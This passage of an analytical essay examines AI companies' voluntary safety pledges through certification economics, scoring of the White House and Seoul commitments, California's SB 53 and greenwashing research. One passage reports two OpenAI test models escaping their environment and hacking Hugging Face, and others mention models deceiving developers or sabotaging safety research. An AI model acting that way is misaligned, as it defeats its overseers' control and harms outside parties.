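A certificate that gives the exact value is worth nothing to the weakest company and $80 million to the strongest. The certifier can charge about $40 million and sell to the top three companies, or charge about $60 million and sell to the top two. Either way, the certifier earns around $120 million.

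If the certificate shows only that a company passed a standard that all five can meet, customers will pay $60 million, the average, for any certified service. A certificate is then worth $40 million to every company, and the certifier can sell all five for just under $200 million. The certifier earns more, but customers know no more about any particular company than they did before. Even the strongest company buys a certificate, because customers would otherwise take it for the weakest.

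How the certifier charges affects this result. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators worried that credit rating agencies inflated their ratings because better ratings earned them higher fees, and reformers proposed flat fees paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that a certifier whose fee can depend on the result can maximise its profit while revealing everything, whereas one with a flat fee has to give some weak and strong sellers the same certificate so that both will pay. If regulators want customers to learn more, they may therefore have to regulate what certifiers publish as well as how they charge. Pollrich and Strausz note that certifiers can't compensate for a restricted fee in this way if they can't adjust what they disclose.

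Real labels vary in how much they reveal. *Coarse Grades* compares two labels for household appliances in the United States. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. Certifiers that award a simple pass, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

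A certifier may have an honest reason to report only a pass instead of exact grades. Exact grades may discourage middling companies from applying, and then customers learn nothing about them from the certifier. A pass that few weak companies can get would also do well on the likelihood-ratio test. The certificate in the example fails because its standard is so low that every company meets it.

Lizzeri's result also depends on the certifier being a monopolist. Competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, because a rival can offer the strongest company a certificate that sets it apart. The White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors, so AI auditors could come to compete in this way. But competition may also reward auditors for pleasing the companies that pay them, an incentive problem that researchers have tested in an experiment.

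### A promise that everybody makes

Defenders of voluntary pledges could reasonably argue that the pledges are meant mainly to change what companies do, not to inform customers. If all six signatories of the accord hire an auditor, nobody can use that fact to choose between them, but some of them might not have hired one without the accord.

This objection correctly distinguishes information from commitment. A claim's value as information depends on how much more often strong companies make it than weak ones, while its value as a commitment depends on how much making it changes companies' behavior. A claim can have either kind of value without the other. Education in Spence's model gives employers information without making anybody more productive, and a pledge that every company signs could make all of them safer without helping a customer choose.

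A pledge's effect on conduct could even be larger than the benefit of a weakly informative claim. If all 100 companies in the earlier example, 30 strong and 70 weak, sign a pledge that leads 10 of the weak ones to become strong, the chance that any given signatory is strong rises from 30% to 40%. That is slightly higher than the 39% chance for companies making the claim in the earlier table, where 90% of strong companies and 60% of weak ones made it.

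A pledge could change conduct in several ways. A safety manager at Birch could use it to win a budget argument. Governments could later turn the pledge's text into law, as the accord's signatories have suggested, or use it to guide enforcement, as the European Commission does with its code of practice.

Customers can create pressure as well, but only if they can see some of the difference between companies. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, extend the theory to sellers who choose how good to make their products. A certifier gives buyers better information, which gives sellers more reason to improve quality, though quality still falls short of what it would be if buyers were fully informed. A claim that any company can make, however it behaves, gives none of them this incentive. Any effect on conduct then has to come from people inside the companies,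 regulators or the courts.

The wording of a pledge also affects how much it commits a company to do. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" requires Birch to do something it may not have done before, and outsiders can check whether it did. "Work towards safe AI as appropriate" requires no identifiable change, so Birch can keep that promise by carrying on as before. Outsiders can't tell from a signature whether a pledge changed a company's practice, because companies that changed and companies that didn't will both have signed. Finding out requires comparing what companies did after signing with what they would probably have done anyway.

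## Have AI companies kept the safety pledges they signed?

Researchers have mostly studied whether signatories of AI safety pledges did what they promised, because nobody can observe what a company would have done if it hadn't signed. According to the public record, signatories of the 2023 White House commitments did about half of what they promised. Of the 20 signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, 12 published the safety framework they had promised, and assessors disagree about how many of those 12 should count.

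### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators covering the eight commitments, for a total of 480 items. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, and the whole team settled the rest.

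For example, the researchers turned the vague promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product, into two conditions. A company's documents had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had built trust and safety assessments into their preparations for launching a model and had authorised their teams to block malicious users. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team, although it had set up a Safety and Security Committee. Someone else could reasonably have accepted the committee, but because the conditions are explicit, anyone can see which test OpenAI failed and argue about it.

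OpenAI still came first overall with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was about 53%, although versions of the paper differ by a point either way. Averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
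| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies had no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

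Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper's results section gives a higher average for this commitment, 22.9%, and one company's score would account for exactly that difference. The detailed score sheet gives Palantir full marks because it doesn't develop frontier models, but the list of zeros includes it. Half of Palantir's 14 points in that score sheet are for promises that the researchers thought didn't apply to it.

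Some indicators didn't distinguish between the signatories. For example, all 16 companies passed the one on joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium, so a company's claim to have joined a forum on AI safety doesn't set it apart from the others.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company did nothing. Salesforce had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, which may well have covered misuse, societal risks and national security, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because its documents didn't show that the exercises covered all three.

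Model weights are an even harder case. Suppose Alder keeps its weights on isolated machines and publishes nothing about this, because a description might help a thief. Birch keeps its weights on an ordinary company server and also publishes nothing, so both companies score zero.

The real scores leave the same uncertainty, because the public record fits two explanations equally well. Five companies scored above zero on weight security, and 11 scored zero. If every company that protected its weights published some evidence of it, then only those five protected their weights. If only half of them published evidence, then ten companies protected their weights, and five of the 11 zeros are misleading.

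The companies' best defence is that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on all of them. It might also have good reasons for not publishing, such as security or a confidential agreement with a government.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, but argue that it is fair to judge them on what they disclosed because the pledge was public and prominent and the companies had said they supported transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. At least one company publicly met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal model weights.

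There is a good argument for publishing more, but a zero isn't evidence that a company broke its promise. The overall scores measure how much of the pledge each company has shown it kept.

How much a zero score means depends on the promise. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. A reward scheme can hardly work if outsiders haven't heard of it, so the lack of public evidence strongly suggests that these companies had no open scheme. A zero on weight security is much weaker evidence that a company did nothing, because a careful company has a reason to stay quiet. Not submitting a report to a transparency index is weaker evidence still. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), a December 2025 index, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers had to compile reports for six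 others. Anthropic was one of the six, despite having the second-highest score on the White House commitments.

A point can also overstate how well a company has kept a pledge. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

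Companies sometimes scored themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta counted its public releases about its models as keeping the promise to share information, while the researchers gave that point only for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce credited itself for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't specify that it covered its AI systems. Both companies may have been truthful, because they read the commitments more loosely than the researchers did and the text doesn't rule out their reading.

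### What companies promised in Seoul

The next big pledge avoided part of this problem by making publication one of the promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the White House one and included G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China.

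The text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats many of the 2023 promises, including red-teaming and protecting model weights. It also commits each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The companies promised to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
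- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- be open about how they were carrying all this out.

The last promise exempts information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company decides what is disproportionate. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

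Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that published a framework. Ten were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had each published a document, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

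The deadline seems to have made a difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of these frameworks in 2025. METR had counted all 12 by that March, so at least seven must have appeared within about three months, around the time of the French summit. Some of those companies might have published anyway, but the timing would be quite a coincidence. The effect wore off quickly. METR still counted only 12 in December, so companies that hadn't published within a few weeks of the deadline still hadn't done so ten months after it.

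### Does a hedged policy keep the promise?

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published its own assessment nine days after the 10 February deadline. It concluded that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge in public. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, both of which appear on METR's list of companies that published.

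METR records whether a framework exists, and warns that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing its substance. The Midas Project asked whether the document contained what the company had promised. Meta's claim that it had published its framework and a critic's claim that it hadn't kept the whole pledge could therefore both be true.

Much of the argument is about hedges in the companies' own policies. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protections against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains neither condition. Google had a serious reason for its hedge, because some precautions do much less good if competitors release equally dangerous models without them. But Google, like the other signatories,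 pledged to keep its own risks below its own thresholds, whatever the others do. Meta's hedge is harder to defend, because almost any costly precaution could turn out to be commercially impracticable.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company.

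METR's comparison of the frameworks from December 2025 shows how much the answer depends on the test:

| What counts as keeping the pledge | Signatories that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Publishing any document in response | 14 |
| Publishing a framework for severe risks | 12 |
| Also setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Also giving conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

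The first row includes IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March, METR (2025) described these as "similar documents" to the frameworks. By contrast, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, which must include IBM and Samsung, failed to honour the commitment.

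The third row is a little stricter than the pledge, because companies can define thresholds in other ways under the Seoul text, such as by estimates of risk. The last row is close to the text's provision for extreme cases. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI passed it, and they did so by giving conditions for a halt, which is easier than halting.

### Where the pledges stand in late 2026

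The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers seven of the Seoul signatories. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published one when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, 16 months after the deadline.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has published a safety framework at all. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list had it as missing, as did the institute's July edition.

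The same two editions also record how far each company has put its framework into practice, and non-disclosure is a problem here too. In November, the institute described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", citing xAI's own answers to a survey. In July, when xAI hadn't returned the survey, the institute wrote that "implementation is in progress". The simplest explanation is that the first label relied on xAI's survey answers, which the institute didn't have for the second edition, though xAI may instead have dismantled some of its safeguards or adopted a more demanding policy.

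More importantly, the July index found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. All four are among the six companies in the last row of the table, so fewer might pass that test today.

It is less clear whether they have broken the Seoul pledge. One paragraph commits them not to deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below the threshold. But the introduction says their approaches "may evolve" and applies this to every numbered paragraph, including that one. Under a literal reading, a company could withdraw its promise to halt, publish its reasons, and still say it follows the Seoul commitments. A reader who took the promise at face value in 2024 would reasonably feel cheated. The governments that announced the pledge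 didn't appoint anyone to settle such disputes.

The duty to explain changes should help outsiders keep track of them, but checking whether companies comply takes a lot of work. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, five of them since February 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks, involved coding 710 rows of commitments, 249 of which were disputed enough to need a second, blind coding.

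The White House scores are almost two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the scoring. They date from when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The International AI Safety Report also states that companies kept earlier pledges inconsistently, but it cites a single study whose best and worst results, for watermarking and weight security, match those of Wang and colleagues, so it isn't separate confirmation.

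### What "signatory" predicted

All 16 companies could call themselves signatories of the White House commitments, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and the date of signing predicted scores much better than signatory status did. Forum members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

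Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge fitted the early signers' businesses better, which is plausible because the White House wrote the July version with frontier developers in mind. But the study gave points only for published evidence, and the forum's members are large or prominent developers that publish a great deal about their models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much companies publish rather than how well they kept the pledge.

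Five of the six companies behind the 2026 White House accord also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. If that is any guide, the accord's signatories will also vary widely in their conduct.

None of this shows whether signatories behave better than companies that never signed, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. The Future of Life Institute's nine companies allow a rough comparison for Seoul, since two of them, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, didn't sign:

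| | Published a framework | Published none |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 5 | 2 |
| Didn't sign | 0 | 2 |

All five companies with a framework had signed, and so had two of the four without one. Signing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 as evidence that a company has published a framework. This is useful evidence, but a single company could change the ratio considerably. If Alibaba Cloud published a framework, it would fall to 1.25. The ratio also reflects only whether companies published a document that most of them had promised to publish, not how strong their safety practices are.

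Even this modest link doesn't show that signing changed what companies did. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before it signed in Seoul, so it was partly pledging to do what it already did. Mistral signed the same text on the same day and still had no framework two years later.

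## What does compliance mean when the company wrote the rules?

The Seoul pledge left each company to write its own safety framework, and nobody could make a signatory follow what it had written. California now can, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains.

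### California's SB 53

The duty falls on large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The operative text, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that only its own staff use.

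The law requires a company to address every required topic but sets no minimum for what it must promise on any of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

This makes a strict policy easier to breach than a lax one. Suppose Alder promises in its framework that outside specialists will test every major model for at least six weeks before release, while Birch promises in its own to consider outside testing where appropriate. Alder's testers start late and get only five weeks with its next model. Birch considers outside testing for its next model and decides against it. Alder has broken its framework and could be fined, while Birch can truthfully say that it complied with its own.

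The same thing would happen even if the companies were equally conscientious. Take the earlier market of 30 strong companies and 70 weak ones. Suppose each strong company's framework contains 40 specific promises, each weak company's contains five, and every company has a 98% chance of keeping any given promise, independently of the others.

- A strong company keeps all 40 with a probability of 0.98^40, or about 45%.
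- A weak company keeps all five with a probability of 0.98^5, or about 90%.

The claim "we complied with our whole framework" then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. About 13 strong companies and 63 weak ones can make it truthfully, so a customer who hears it should lower her estimate that the company is strong from 30% to 17%. The numbers are invented, but her estimate should fall whenever strong companies promise a lot more than weak ones and are only slightly better at keeping each promise.

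The fines are probably too small to change much by themselves. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Bad publicity may hurt more, but it has the same bias against companies that make promises, because a broken promise is more newsworthy than one never made.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm behind Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them in more detail:

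| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must follow their own framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The bill text published by the New York State Senate requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. That might give New York's attorney general an argument against a framework as thin as Birch's. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will judge Birch partly by rules Birch wrote.

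### How much the frameworks promise

The frameworks are public, so readers can compare them instead of relying on a claim of compliance alone. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, compared 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

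Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already put each of those practices in writing, so it is hard for the others to argue that no company could promise them.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework that copied the best practices there would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. For analysing and evaluating risks, the figures were 39% and 17%. Companies have a decent excuse for the gap in risk analysis, since nobody yet knows how to estimate some of these risks well. The excuse is weaker for governance, because companies can involve internal auditors without any new science, yet seven of the 12 frameworks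 scored zero on this.

The scores need some caution because SaferAI was marking companies against its own idea of good risk management. The criteria follow a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the paper. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since, so the ranking may have changed.

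Still, the results show how much the meaning of "we follow our framework" can vary. They also show the problem with SB 53's incentives. A company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would score three times the median, but it would also give California's attorney general many more promises to enforce.

### What would count as a breach?

Even when a framework covers a topic, its wording may make a breach almost impossible to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers describe what counts as a violation under SB 53 as "legally unclear".

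OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its duties in California and the European Union, contains both loose and firm wording. The right-hand column gives what an attorney general would have to show:

| What OpenAI wrote | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|
| It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing, because a company that "may" ask experts may also not ask them |
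| It estimates risks using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Tiers were both appropriate and practicable for a particular model, and OpenAI didn't use them |
| It won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" | The risks exceeded a level that OpenAI judges case by case |
| It publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Thirty days passed and OpenAI had published nothing |

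The rule in the third row restricts OpenAI on paper, and may well do so in practice if its staff take it seriously. But an outsider who thinks a model is too dangerous can't show that OpenAI broke this rule without showing that OpenAI agreed, or that no reasonable company could have disagreed.

Firmer rules can also be unclear, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex showed in February 2026. The coding model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read that policy as requiring special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

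OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. According to Nolan, OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

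OpenAI wrote the rule, explained what it meant on the day it mattered, and chose the tests that showed it didn't apply. Its reading may be the one its staff had always intended, but a regulator who disagreed would have to win the argument on each of those points. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. By then OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It describes three capability tiers for most of them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released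 the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of these models in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Under the older policy, it had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. That rating means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself, which is very close to the newer framework's description of tier 3, so a careful reader could easily infer the missing cyber tier.

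The framework's text also helps OpenAI more than the complaint suggests. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory", and argued that monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before it. OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches but never quite promised to publish the tier, so the missing numbers aren't clearly a breach.

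OpenAI's handling of loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control under the framework. Separately, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, including their results, by the time it releases a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to mass casualties or enormous damage. Yet the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, and Forlini reports that the models' safety reports have no section on it.

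If OpenAI made the estimate, a summary should be public. If it didn't, it hasn't done something it said in writing that it was doing. OpenAI may have a good answer, such as that it published the summary somewhere else, or that its work on AI self-improvement covers the part of this risk for which its tiers are more than "exploratory". But its reply to Fortune was about how its two policies relate, and didn't settle the point.

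OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under California law and describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A cautious lawyer at any company would recommend this arrangement, with modest promises in the binding document and ambitious ones in the other. Nothing shows that OpenAI split its policies for this reason. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so a court might decide that both count as its framework under the law. Until one does, "we follow our safety framework" could refer to either document.

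Neither complaint appears to have led to a ruling. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety rules. The disputed wording may therefore change before a court interprets it.

### Changing the rule before it applies

A company that is about to miss its own target can change it. Security claims illustrate this well because a security standard has to specify which attackers it covers.

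In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release a model that it thought might substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Its policy required stronger protection for the weights of such a model. Shortly before the requirement applied, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude employees who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". It then said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams.

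Suppose Anthropic's security was the same the day before the amendment and the day after, and an engineer with that access could have stolen the weights on either day. The claim "we meet our security standard" would then have been false on the first day and true on the second. The exclusion isn't small, since an outsider who takes over such an engineer's account may get the same access.

The change has a reasonable defence. Protecting weights against the people who work with them is much harder than keeping strangers out, and a company may decide to leave the harder task for a later standard. The timing may also be innocent, since people tend to read a rule most closely just before they have to obey it, and only then notice that it demands more than they meant. But we would equally expect this timing from a company that couldn't meet its old standard, and outsiders can't tell from the amendment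 alone which explanation is right.

Other developers were making security claims of their own in mid-2025, and these were no easier to compare:

- Google DeepMind reported reaching the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, as its own framework recommended.
- OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, without specifying which attackers it could stop.
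- xAI claimed that its security would prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", but published no evidence for this.

Google DeepMind's claim is the easiest to believe, largely because the second level is modest. A claim to have met a more ambitious standard would deserve more doubt and, if true, more credit. Readers can't make these distinctions if each company writes only that its security meets its own requirements.

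The weakened pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 are a larger example. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Someone less worried might call the same changes realistic.

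Some pledges to pause now depend on what competitors do. The argument for this is the same as for Google's hedge about its Seoul promises, but the condition changes what the pledge requires. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to pause at a threshold unless the other has already crossed it without pausing. Once one crosses without pausing, the other can follow and still comply fully with its framework. To catch a breach, an outsider would need to know what both companies' models could do and when. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

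SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. This is an improvement. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without change logs and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding. However, the law doesn't require advance notice, and nobody has to approve the reasons. Read literally, it would let a company weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. A court might hold the company to the version that was public on Tuesday, but the text doesn't settle this.

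### The case for flexible rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains why California didn't write the rules itself. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

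One of SB 53's own fixed rules has aged badly. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said this didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. Under the definitions AGORA reproduces, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without anyone being hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

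Legislators had settled those definitions ten months earlier. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. It had opposed the law before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. A company can fix a gap like this in its own framework in an afternoon, but a legislature may need a year.

Companies would also have even more reason to make only vague promises if they could never revise them. Alder might commit to six weeks of outside testing if it could shorten the period after learning that four weeks find just as many problems, but not if the commitment were permanent.

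These are good arguments for letting companies write and revise their own rules, but the approach Ziosi describes also depends on somebody checking whether companies follow those rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has mostly borne this out. Both public complaints against OpenAI came from a small non-profit that compared the company's safety reports with its policies. Ziosi agrees that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

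OpenAI could also have made its compliance easier to check by publishing a paragraph on why GPT-6 Astra had no tier for loss of control. This would not have required it to give up any flexible phrase in its framework.

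## What has research on greenwashing found?

Companies were publishing claims about pollution for decades before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. Governments require many of them to report their emissions, so researchers can compare the claims with the emissions. Several researchers have studied claims that were true, or at least broke no rules, to see whether the companies making them polluted less than others.

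### False, vague and selective claims

Greenwashing is communication that leads people to an overly favourable view of a company's environmental conduct. This definition follows Lyon and Montgomery (2015). Their paper, *The Means and End of Greenwash*, found almost 800 academic articles that mentioned the word but no consensus on its meaning. Some earlier definitions required an intention to mislead, or covered only the disclosure of facts. Lyon and Montgomery chose a broader one because people can infer too much from a careful statement, whatever the company intended.

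Some greenwash is false, such as a fake certificate on a product. Vague claims such as "eco-friendly" are harder to refute because nobody has specified what would make them true. In selective disclosure, a company publishes true favourable facts and leaves out unfavourable ones. Lyon and Montgomery give the example of a claim that hand driers protect the environment because they save trees from becoming paper towels. The driers may well save trees, but the claim leaves out the electricity they use.

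A survey of 3,777 people for the US Federal Trade Commission tested what people infer from environmental claims. When a product was described only as "green", 61% assumed it had recycled content, and 27% assumed it had no environmental drawbacks. Even when "green" was explained as meaning "made with recycled material", 31% assumed the product was green in other ways.

Doubtful environmental claims are common. The European Commission's 2020 study of 150 such claims found that 53% were vague, misleading or unfounded, and that 40% had no supporting evidence. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, found fault with 98% of the 2,219 products it checked in 2009, though its criteria were so broad that almost any product would fail. These surveys examined the wording of claims and the evidence behind them. Researchers have to look at what companies did to find out whether a true claim distinguishes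 better companies from worse ones.

### Reporting the reductions and leaving out the rest

The US Department of Energy used to run a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared electric utilities' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the utilities that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions.

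The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study, which used eight years of registry reports. Kim and Lyon checked them against fuel records that utilities had to file with a federal regulator. For 323 of the 550 reports (59%), the company's emissions had gone up.

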